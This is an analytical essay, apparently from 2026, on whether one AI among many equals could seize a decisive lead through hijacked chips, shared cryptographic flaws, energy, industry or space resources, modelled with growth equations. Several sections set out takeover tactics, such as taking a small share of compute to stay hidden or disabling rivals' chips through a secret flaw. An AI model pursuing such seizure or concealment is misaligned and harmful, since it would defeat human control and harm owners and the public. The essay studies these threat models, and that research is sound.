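In 2026 AI developers tried to give defenders a head start. In April Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9, after defenders had had about two months of privileged access, Anthropic launched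 a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

A seven-month jump would be a large lead if every rival were still on the old trend. Defenders benefited from this jump because the company that made it chose to share the advantage. A first mover with a similar advantage might keep it to itself, and its rivals would not know to prepare.

The industry seems to regard the present advantage as temporary. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes a letter published in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The signatories expected more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months. They also wrote of a "defenders' window" in which AI could help repair weaknesses that had accumulated for years. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they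 hoped defenders would get past the stage that favors attackers before attackers could fully exploit it.

### What seized chips are worth

An AI that takes over a data center's software does not control the building. Unless it has willing humans or robots there, it has no good way to stop the owner from cutting the power or the network connection, so it could use the chips only for a limited time. If an AI that already had OpenAI's chips seized another 2.6 million H100s and lost them after a day, it would gain about as much computing as OpenAI's chips provide in 36 hours. This would matter only if the AI used the day for something lasting, such as disabling its rivals.

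How the chips are connected also matters. A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so even a single copy runs on several chips that exchange data very quickly. Training a new model takes far more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100s within two years, if trends continued. That is close to the number the first mover would have to seize, but taking parts of many different sites would not give it one well-connected cluster of that size.

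Connections between sites limit what the first mover could do with stolen chips, but smaller clusters would still be useful. They could run extra copies of a model. They could also run experiments, and Epoch AI notes that most of the computing power OpenAI put into research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. One million H100s could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

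The seizure would also be hard to hide, and customers would probably notice first. Computing power was scarce in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30%. Few chips sit idle when prices are rising like that, so an AI that took a quarter of the pool would interrupt work that people had paid for. Electricity use would be a poor warning sign. The world's AI chips draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but a hijacked chip draws much the same power as one doing paid work.

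The AI could take less and try to stay hidden. If it took 5% of the capacity of every machine in the pool, it would gain the equivalent of about 490,000 H100s. That would increase the computing power of an AI with OpenAI's holdings by about 28%, but it is less than a fifth of what the AI would need to outweigh the other four developers.

### A flaw that every rival shares

These obstacles matter less if an AI only needs to stop its rivals from using their chips, rather than use those chips itself. An AI with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100s would face four other developers with a combined 4.38 million. If it disabled just over 60% of their chips, it would have more computing power than all four together, without having to run any stolen chips. If it could capture working chips instead, just over 30% would be enough.

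The leading AI developers share suppliers, which could make them easier to disable together than rivals with entirely separate systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both have contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Anthropic also rents SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center. A flaw in the software that one of these suppliers uses to manage its machines could affect several developers at once. Most of the leading developers also depend on the same chip makers, operating systems and encryption methods.

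Encryption is the example with the most recent evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

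In a more serious case, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on December 5 that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement and did not name the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

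A secret weakness of this kind could suit a first mover very well, provided it could be sure the attack worked. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that some attacks are easier to verify than others. Anyone with the code can confirm an attack that recovers keys within hours, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK. A subtle speedup like the AES result is harder to check, and often needs human experts even when there is a computer-checked proof.

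The first mover would also have to protect itself before striking, since it uses the same encryption and much of the same software as its rivals. They might see it replacing those systems and wonder why. After an attack, rivals could restore disabled systems from backups unless the first mover had destroyed hardware or the only copies of their models. The owners of the data centers would also be looking for whoever was responsible.

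The December case gives some support to those who expect a balance of power, because two competitors found such weaknesses independently and so neither was the only one with an attack of this kind. But the statement does not give the time between the discoveries. If one company was even a few weeks ahead, it had more than enough time for an attack as fast as Slammer, which took ten minutes to spread.

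## Land, energy, industry and space as the resource to seize

### The argument from unclaimed energy

The chips outside the five leading AI developers amount to only about 1.6 times what those developers use. There is far more unused energy to seize, because less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson bases his "grabbing new resources" argument on this fact. A country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power to take the rest of the sun's energy, along with other unclaimed resources such as the high seas. If raw materials did not run short, its output could grow a billionfold. The country would then control more than 99.9% of the Solar System's resources.

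Davidson doubts that seizing new resources would change who is ahead. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if the others expect it to dominate them once it has taken everything. But he leaves the question open. He also thinks that the first mover might get most of the resources, or that the leader might credibly promise to respect the others' sovereignty, which would give them less reason to resist.

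The doubt is more serious among twenty equal AIs, because the balance of power would not change if each took a proportional share. The first mover needs a way to turn a small head start into control of most of the shared resources, such as by keeping the others out.

Davidson also distinguishes locking in a lead from creating one. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology nears its limits, the others catch up and the country's share falls. If the country takes 90% of the Solar System first, it can keep its share permanently. Equal AIs have no lead to lock in, so this part of the argument would apply only to a first mover that had already gained a temporary majority another way, such as by seizing chips.

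### How small a share would be enough

A first mover needs far less than the billionfold figure suggests. Suppose the twenty AIs equally divide the 18 trillion watts the world uses today, so each has 0.9 trillion. To match the other nineteen combined, one would have to add 16.2 trillion watts. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 trillion watts. The first mover would therefore need to cover about 0.3% of the land with panels, an area roughly the size of California.

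Land is hardly a shared resource, though, since nearly all of it belongs to states that defend their territory. An AI would have to buy or lease the site, or work with a government with spare desert. Minerals could also run short. By Binder's figures, supplying 18 trillion watts with the panel design he studied would use about a third of known cesium reserves, though he thinks designs without cesium should be possible.

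Nobody owns the sites in space, and a solar collector in a suitable orbit is always in sunlight. Panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 47,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Denmark, to generate 16.2 trillion watts. Binder's thin plastic panels weigh about 100 grams per square meter, so these collectors would weigh 4.7 million tons. Lifting them from Earth would take 47,000 launches of 100 tons each, and the world currently makes a few hundred launches a year. The first mover would also need machines in space to use the energy. It would probably have to build most of this equipment there, from moons, asteroids or planets, so the time required depends on how fast machines can make more machines.

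### One company against the world

Davidson considers the same problem for a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The world's productive physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. The company could not buy a majority of it even by spending $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital. But it might buy $1 trillion of machines that build more machines. If that stock doubled nine times, the company would have $512 trillion of physical capital.

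The table shows how long this takes at different doubling times if everyone else's capital stays constant. The last column uses the same arithmetic to give the head start that one of the twenty AIs would need to outweigh its nineteen equal rivals combined, if their machines had not yet begun to multiply.

| Doubling time | For $1 trillion to pass $400 trillion | Head start needed against 19 equals |
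|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 years | 8.5 years |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 10 days | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |

Davidson gives the company nine months before a competitor catches up, so it succeeds if its capital doubles every month and fails badly if it doubles every year. He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, because he expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. He later added that he should have considered the much more capable AI that might follow a period of rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software. Such an AI might design machines that replicate faster, so he now finds the company's success more plausible.

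The company would still have to acquire the first trillion dollars' worth of machines. Most factories, and the people who know how to run them, are spread around the world. Davidson expects American AIs to direct workers in German factories, for example. The new robots would then be on German soil, so controlling the AIs would not automatically give the company control of what they built.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

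Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced workers. The economy could then manufacture everything it needs, including its workforce. Binder estimates that, with 2017 production methods, it could double about once a year if it reinvested all its output, or once every 20 months if half the output went to something other than growth.

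The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this result against several obstacles. With doubled mining costs and realistic construction delays, the doubling time is between nine months and 1.2 years. The cost of robots matters little, because a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Energy matters more, because an economy that gave up fossil fuels for solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

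Better use of existing methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the third part of the series. Equipment that lasts thirty years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, so builders would switch to cheap machines that wear out quickly. They might also revive older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which would save money when cheap robots can do the work.

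In the fourth part, Binder argues that a power system cannot double faster than it can produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself. He describes plastic solar panels designed to last one year, with overnight storage and power lines 1,000 kilometers long. This system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, which alone would allow a doubling every week. Including the factories that make the parts and the delays in building them raises the minimum doubling time to about 16 days. The rest of the economy might grow more slowly, since chips and robots have longer supply chains than solar panels. A reader of the series suggested that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck.

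These speeds apply to an economy already organized for growth. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. Binder therefore expects the first doubling to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity generation, which would take two more years to double again. A first mover needs only a few doublings against nineteen rivals, but the first few are the slowest. By the time its industry was doubling every year, its rivals would have had several years to watch it grow.

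Figures for actual robots support the slow start. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Production of robotic arms was 570,000 but was doubling only every eight years. In April 2026 most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because few of the machines could yet do much useful work. Other robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

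Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Suppliers of precision gears for robot joints can currently support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 is plausible if the gear makers expand aggressively. Ten million robots running around the clock would work as many hours as about 44 million people, a small fraction of the billions who do physical work. The forecast assumes that human managers and workers run the expansion, so it excludes robots building robots, the main reason to expect faster growth.

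### Tiny replicators and the heat they give off

Self-copying machines smaller than a bacterium could in principle multiply far faster than factories. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) analyzes the extreme case, in which such machines turn all living matter into copies of themselves. Nobody has built one, and Freitas thought they would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident. If each machine copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing slowed the process, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

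Heat would slow the replicators down, because breaking and remaking chemical bonds on this scale releases so much energy that the fastest ones would burn the material they feed on. Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. Faster replicators would run hotter, so monitors would notice them sooner. Peter McCluskey replied that the heat limit might be too reassuring, because replicators could destroy living things without fully converting them, which would release much less heat.

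Freitas's limit is also less reassuring about a balance of power than about the biosphere. In his 20-month case, the replicators give off about 10,000 trillion watts, more than 500 times what humanity uses now. The first mover in the earlier example needs only 16.2 trillion watts, less than 0.2% of that, and would barely affect the planet's temperature. Closer monitoring might still detect it. Freitas calculated that replicators spread over the seabed would produce a clear temperature signal at about 2 trillion watts, an eighth of what the first mover needs, but someone would have to be measuring the water near the bottom to notice.

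Growth on Earth has a more general heat limit. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that at the rate of growth of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the sun's within two hundred years. Current use is about one ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the two would be equal after just over thirteen more doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about thirteen years. Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. An AI could pass its rivals long before it reached this limit, but it would eventually have to move into space to keep growing.

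### Taking the Solar System

The usual proposal for capturing most of the sun's energy is a swarm of mirrors in orbit around it. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong suggests taking Mercury apart for material. Half of its mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer about half a millimeter thick, which is enough for mirrors. In the plan he and Anders Sandberg worked out, dismantling the planet takes about 31 years.

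Going from the 18 trillion watts humanity uses today to a third of the sun's output would take about 43 doublings, or 43 years if the equipment doubles yearly and three and a half years if it doubles monthly. The first mover could pass its rivals after a small part of this growth. But it would have to survive the early period, when its few machines in space were still weaker than everything its rivals had on Earth. It would also find it hard to hide the rockets carrying its factories.

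Being early would be most valuable if the first mover could stop others from following. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists seizing space resources and blocking everyone else among the things that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to do. It calls the list speculative and assumes that the project is far ahead of the rest of the world. Among twenty equally capable AIs, the others could launch soon after the first, and equipment in orbit is exposed to attack from the ground. I think the weakest part of the argument from space is the assumption that one AI could hold such a blockade against nineteen others.

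### Who would reach the stars first

There are even more resources outside the Solar System. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that about six hours of the sun's energy would be enough to start settling the entire reachable universe. They wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why no aliens have come here. They assumed that people can eventually do anything nature does and automate any task. Their model payload is a 30-gram self-copying machine that builds whatever else it needs from local material. Launchers at home accelerate the probe, but it has to carry its own fuel to stop.

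The fuel needed for braking limits a probe's speed. To stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, a fusion rocket must weigh about 20 kilograms. The weight rises to 13.6 tons at 80% of light speed and more than a billion tons at 99%. The paper therefore uses 35-ton fission probes at 50% of light speed, 15-ton fusion probes at 80% and 5-kilogram antimatter probes at 99%.

The six-hour figure also depends heavily on the 30-gram payload. Armstrong and Sandberg give an upper bound of 500 tons, based on a cautious 1980 design that would have needed 500 years to copy itself. If energy rose in proportion to payload, six hours would become more than 11,000 years. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a LessWrong summary, notes that dust may also make it impossible to launch the whole project directly from the sun, because matter is much denser between stars than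 between galaxies.

Leaving first does not guarantee arriving first. If a second probe leaves later but flies faster, it catches up at a distance, in light-years, of

delay in years ÷ (1/first speed − 1/second speed)

with both speeds as fractions of the speed of light.

| First probe | Later probe | Overtakes if 1 year behind | Overtakes if 10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.3 light-years | 13 light-years |
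| 80% | 99% | 4.2 light-years | 42 light-years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 110 light-years | 1,100 light-years |

The nearest star is about 4.2 light-years away, so far that if an AI launched fission probes and a rival launched faster fusion probes a year later, the rival would reach every star first. Leaving early helps much more near the speed of light, where later improvements can add very little speed. If both sides fly at the same speed, the first to leave arrives first at every place it has aimed for, and machines that double in number every few weeks could use a year's head start to build a strong defense.

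Seizing other stars would not help an AI overpower its rivals on Earth in the near term. Anything sent to the nearest star could not return with new resources for more than eight years. With a 50% efficient launcher, sending one fusion probe would take about as much energy as the world now uses in three years, so anyone who sent many would already control a huge industry in space. An AI could claim the stars after it had won, or use them to make an existing lead permanent.

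### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars states from claiming any part of space as territory, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by declaration or by occupation. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies. Governments must authorize and supervise what their companies do in space, so an AI could not avoid the treaty by acting through a private firm.

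The Outer Space Treaty doesn't limit how much sunlight anyone may collect. The United States and several other countries also hold that a company may own the material it extracts from an asteroid, even though nobody can own the asteroid itself. A first mover could therefore use a large part of the Solar System without claiming any of it. Shutting others out would clearly violate the treaty, which guarantees all states free access to celestial bodies, but no international body enforces it, and any member can withdraw with a year's notice. The treaty also wasn't written to settle how rivals should divide resources in space, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts races to grab them among the great challenges that advanced AI may bring.

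### Whether the large pools are the slow ones

The table compares these pools with the computing power that an AI might seize.

| Pool | Size compared with what the AIs hold | Time to gain a decisive amount |
|---|---|---|
| Other owners' chips | 1.6 times | Minutes to days, but the owners can cut the power |
| Sunlight on land | 330 times | Probably several years, starting from today's industry |
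| The sun's whole output | 21 trillion times | Longer, since industry in space has to start from almost nothing |

On present evidence, larger pools of resources take longer to use. Chips already exist, but somebody has to build equipment to collect sunlight before it can be used.

Existing industry could become an exception, a resource that is both large and quick to seize. It is already built, and it is worth hundreds of times what the company in Davidson's example could buy in a year. At present an AI could not take much of it by hacking, because people run the factories and can stop work. In a fully automated economy, whoever controlled the software might also control the factories, at least until the owners cut the power.

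The pattern would also not hold if machines could double every ten days, because a six-week head start would then be enough against nineteen rivals. That rate is near the limit of what Binder thinks solar power could support, and far beyond what manufacturers can do now. A first mover might not need such speed if it used the pools in sequence, first disabling its rivals' chips within minutes and then spending years building up its industry. This would work only if the rivals and the governments behind them did not recover in the meantime.

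## Whether an early lead grows or fades

In the earlier example, one AI seizes 6 units from the shared pool and has 7 units to its rivals' combined 19. It is still too weak to defeat them together, but it may not have to seize anything else. If the biggest competitor also grows fastest, the first mover can reinvest what it has until it has more than all its rivals combined. Its lead will shrink if smaller competitors grow faster.

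### How growth depends on size

One equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = kx^p

Here x is an actor's stock of resources, dx/dt is how fast that stock grows, and k measures how efficiently the actor turns resources into more resources. The exponent p describes how growth depends on size. If p is 1, growth is exponential. An actor with twice the resources adds resources twice as fast, so the ratio between two actors with the same k stays constant. Factories that build copies of themselves would grow like this as long as they had enough inputs.

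If p is below 1, each extra unit adds less than the one before, perhaps because the actor uses the best sites first. The leader still adds more units than the follower, but it grows by a smaller percentage. If p is one half, a 10% lead shrinks to 3% by the time the follower has grown 11-fold.

If p is above 1, size raises the growth rate itself. An AI with more computers might run more experiments, for example, and so find better ways to use every computer it has. For p = 2 the solution is

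x(t) = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the starting amount. The stock becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero, which happens sooner for whoever starts with more. Suppose k is 1, the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. The leader diverges at time 0.909, when the follower has reached 1 ÷ (1 − 0.909), or 11. A 10% lead has become an infinite one while the follower has grown only 11-fold.

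The table shows how much each of nineteen equal rivals has grown by the time the leader outweighs them all combined, assuming each rival grows on its own. This threshold is more useful than the point where the leader becomes infinite, because nothing real can reach that point.

| Exponent p | Rivals' growth, if the leader starts 10% ahead | If it starts 1% ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 200 trillion-fold | More than a trillion trillion-fold |
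| 1.5 | 270-fold | 24,000-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 96-fold |
| 3 | 2.4-fold | 7-fold |

An exponent barely above 1 is therefore almost harmless. At 1.1, the rivals would need more energy than the sun produces before a 10% lead became decisive. For such a lead to matter in practice, bigger actors have to grow considerably faster than smaller ones.

Biologists know this equation from work by Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith on molecules that copied themselves before life began. Karev and Berezovskaya (2018), in *Struggle for Existence*, describe its outcomes. When p is below 1, every type of molecule survives. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026) explains that this can happen when copies stick together in pairs, which inhibits further copying. When p is exactly 1, the most efficient copier takes over. When p is above 1, for instance because two copies must meet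 to make a third, a type with an early start can beat a more efficient one. According to *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017), a type that is already dominant can keep out a newcomer with a higher k. With p = 2, an AI that had doubled its holdings by a seizure would stay ahead of any rival less than twice as efficient. *The monetary growth order* (2012) applies the same reasoning to economies with increasing returns, and mentions the genetic code as a possible case of selection that happened once and was permanent.

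Karev and Berezovskaya warn that the equation becomes unrealistic just where its results are most striking, because real populations run into limits. In one of their alternatives, competitors grow exponentially until their combined size reaches a limit, and all of them survive because growth stops before the fastest can crowd out the others. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and one has a 10% higher growth rate. If their combined size can grow 100-fold, the faster one ends up about 1.5 times as large as the other. If it can grow a trillion-fold, the faster one ends up 13 times as large. A huge pool of resources, such as the sun's energy, therefore makes small differences in growth rate more dangerous, even if nobody seizes the pool by force.

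### Accelerating growth and the need for half

Davidson's essay for Forethought applies the p = 2 equation to whole countries. In recent history, output has doubled roughly every 30 years. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size if both grow at that rate. Davidson argues that AI that could do all human work would change this, because a country could spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output. The growth rate would keep rising, and the country that started largest would eventually produce over 99% of the world's output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

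Davidson then considers trade, since countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if everyone gained the new technology at once, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world in this way. Davidson thinks that is within reach. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The arithmetic works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

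Trade matters even more among the twenty AIs, where it can decide whether a seizure succeeds. Suppose p is 2 and the first mover has 7 units. If its rivals grow separately, it has more than all nineteen combined by the time each rival has grown by 11%. If the rivals share resources and discoveries so freely that they grow as a single stock of 19, they pull away, and the first mover has grown by 58% when their stock diverges to infinity.

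Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to recreate the steps it lacked. Davidson replies that a temporary loss may be worth accepting. If the United States had over half of world output and a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, it would still have over half. It might instead reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserved its lead. A few weeks of slower growth would matter little if output later doubled every week.

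This reply depends on both sides losing equally. If an economy with 60% of total output shrank to a third of its size while the others kept trading among themselves and lost nothing, it would produce half as much as the others combined. An AI that had just attacked its suppliers might well be in that position.

### Whether rivals could copy the leader

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can study what a leader sells or publishes instead of making the same discoveries themselves. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can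 also train their own models on a leading model's answers, or take a robot apart to learn how it works.

To stop its technology from spreading, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson doubts that a normal government would try, although a group that had seized power or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian states might. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent this spread. A single AI could do this more easily than a country because it has no competing companies inside it, but it would also have to give up income from selling its best technology.

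The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed that secrecy would take such an effort. He argued that technology leaks only as fast as humans work. If AIs made a country's research a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to reverse-engineer its products, which would be obsolete by then. Six months of research at that speed would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress. Spying would also become harder once AIs replaced the human staff, because foreign governments would have no employees to bribe. Kokotajlo thought it would be easier to stop AIs from leaking than to stop an entire industry of people.

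Davidson agreed about the spies, but thought most diffusion comes from sales and publications. He added that AI could speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues the inventor lacked. Kokotajlo then realized that they had pictured different situations. He had imagined superintelligent AI on one side and people on the other. He accepted that diffusion might be almost a hundred times faster if other countries had equally capable AIs.

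That concession applies to twenty equal AIs, at least at the start. Kokotajlo's argument applies only if the seizure itself creates a lasting gap in ability. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be very large during an explosion of AI software progress, perhaps equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times faster. But he expected the others to reach roughly equal AI once that explosion ended, possibly with years of industrial growth still ahead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to have most of the industry by then, or to have sabotaged its pursuers. They also disagreed about firms such as TSMC, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Davidson thought these firms keep much of their knowledge in people's heads and on offline computers, and could choose to wait and work with the laggard.

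### A simulated race between two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, turned the dispute between feedback and diffusion into a model. It has a leading bloc and a following one, and assumes that AI can replace any human worker. The leader has a head start of between 3 and 24 months, which then fades. After that, the outcome depends on how the gaps in technology, in the use of AI and in hardware affect one another. For technology the equation is

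yearly change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × gap in use

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so a gap of zero means they are equal. λ (lambda) describes how the size of the technology gap affects its own growth. Copying pushes λ below zero, and at −0.14 the gap halves about every five years. If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, λ is above zero and the gap widens by itself. A positive λ has the same role as an exponent above 1 in the growth law. The second number, β, measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely.

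The size of λ matters as well as its sign. In technology alone, a 10% lead shrinks to about 2% after ten years if λ is −0.14, but grows to 30% if λ is 0.1 and to more than a millionfold if λ is 0.5.

A lead can also grow when λ is negative. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI encourages wider use. This loop makes the lead grow if the product of its two links' strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps close. If both gaps close at 20% a year, two equally strong links each need a strength of just over 0.2 on Sytsma's scale of 0 to 1. In most of his simulations, though, a leader in this position soon ran short of hardware and had to spend its extra income on more, which took longer.

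Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random within set ranges, and grouped them by the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In each group, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs. In another 39% to 62%, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and a longer head start or faster investment generally made this more likely. To build that gap in 20 years from an equal start, a leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

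Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ. Sytsma then returned to the point in each run where the leader had become five times richer and let the follower respond. In the strongest response, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its research and data center construction. This prevented the hundredfold gap in about 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and 93% of the others. A strong response that started earlier prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

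The 12% depends partly on how Sytsma defined the response. Even the strongest version of that response lowers λ by only 0.06, so a λ of 0.3 would remain well above zero. The result shows that mild obstruction cannot stop a strong feedback loop, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if rivals destroyed the leader's data centers.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The share of simulations that end in extreme dominance depends on the input values chosen, so if half of them end that way, it doesn't mean extreme dominance has a 50% chance of happening. Sytsma drew λ from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about 62% of the runs had self-reinforcing technology before the simulation began. He presents the results as patterns across many assumptions and says they are not a forecast.

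The top of that range comes from several guesses. Sytsma assumes that AI makes software progress four times faster, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5, and only about 41% of draws would be positive. For other numbers, such as β, he had no historical evidence and chose a wide range.

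About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 (about 5%) did. A reader with a different view of λ can still use the results by combining these two rates with their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing technology is.

| Chance that λ is positive | Resulting chance of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
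| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

These figures rely on Sytsma's other assumptions, including that λ stays the same however wide the gap becomes. He notes that copying may speed up when the follower is far behind, which would turn an endlessly growing lead into a large but limited one. The model also leaves out war. Even a hundredfold gap in income would not necessarily give the leader control. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States does not rule North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

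### What changes with nineteen rivals

A model with two blocs represents twenty AIs poorly. If the 19 rivals stay separate, the first mover matches their combined resources when it is 19 times richer than each of them, so it does not need to be a hundred times richer. At 100 times, it has 84% of the total. If the rivals share technology and hardware completely, the first mover with its 7 units is the follower, and self-reinforcing progress (a positive λ) widens the gap in the rivals' favor. Such progress can therefore protect a balance of power if the rivals are united enough.

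More rivals also make it more likely that at least one copies the leader. If each of the nineteen rivals has a 10% chance of reproducing an advance within a year, and they work independently, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. The others benefit only if that rival shares what it has learned, and it might prefer to become the second giant.

If growth is strongly self-reinforcing, twenty separate AIs might not stay level even without a seizure. With p = 2, a chance lead of 1% is enough to put one AI far ahead by the time the others have grown about a hundredfold. A seizure would upset this already unstable balance sooner.

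Davidson raises a related problem for any group that tries to outgrow the rest. Among twenty equal AIs, eleven could cut off the other nine and leave them behind. Six of the eleven could then do the same to the remaining five, and four of the six to the other two. An AI invited to join the eleven might refuse because it could be among the next to be cut off. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a reliable way of making promises could overcome this fear.

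### Evidence on whether AI progress feeds on itself

Everything so far depends on whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Suppose research speed rises with AI ability x as x^a, because better AI does more of the work. Suppose also that the research needed for each further 1% improvement rises as x^b, because the easy discoveries come first. Then p = 1 + a − b. Evidence that AI helps researchers shows that a is above zero, but a lead grows by itself only if a is larger than b.

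AI does seem to make researchers more productive. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported productivity gains of about fourfold at Anthropic and about twofold in another survey, but urges great caution in interpreting either. Anthropic also found that its staff added eight times as many lines of code with Mythos Preview. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculated that an eightfold rise in code plausibly means that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But if every developer's productivity doubles at about the same time, nobody's lead widens, and the doubling happens only once unless the next model brings another.

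In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before further training teaches it skills such as solving problems. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

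AI-assisted research could produce such a jump, but so could the end of a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training and, once it succeeded, could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. The data are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, which describes a single change of pace, whereas feedback with *a* larger than *b* should make the line keep getting steeper.

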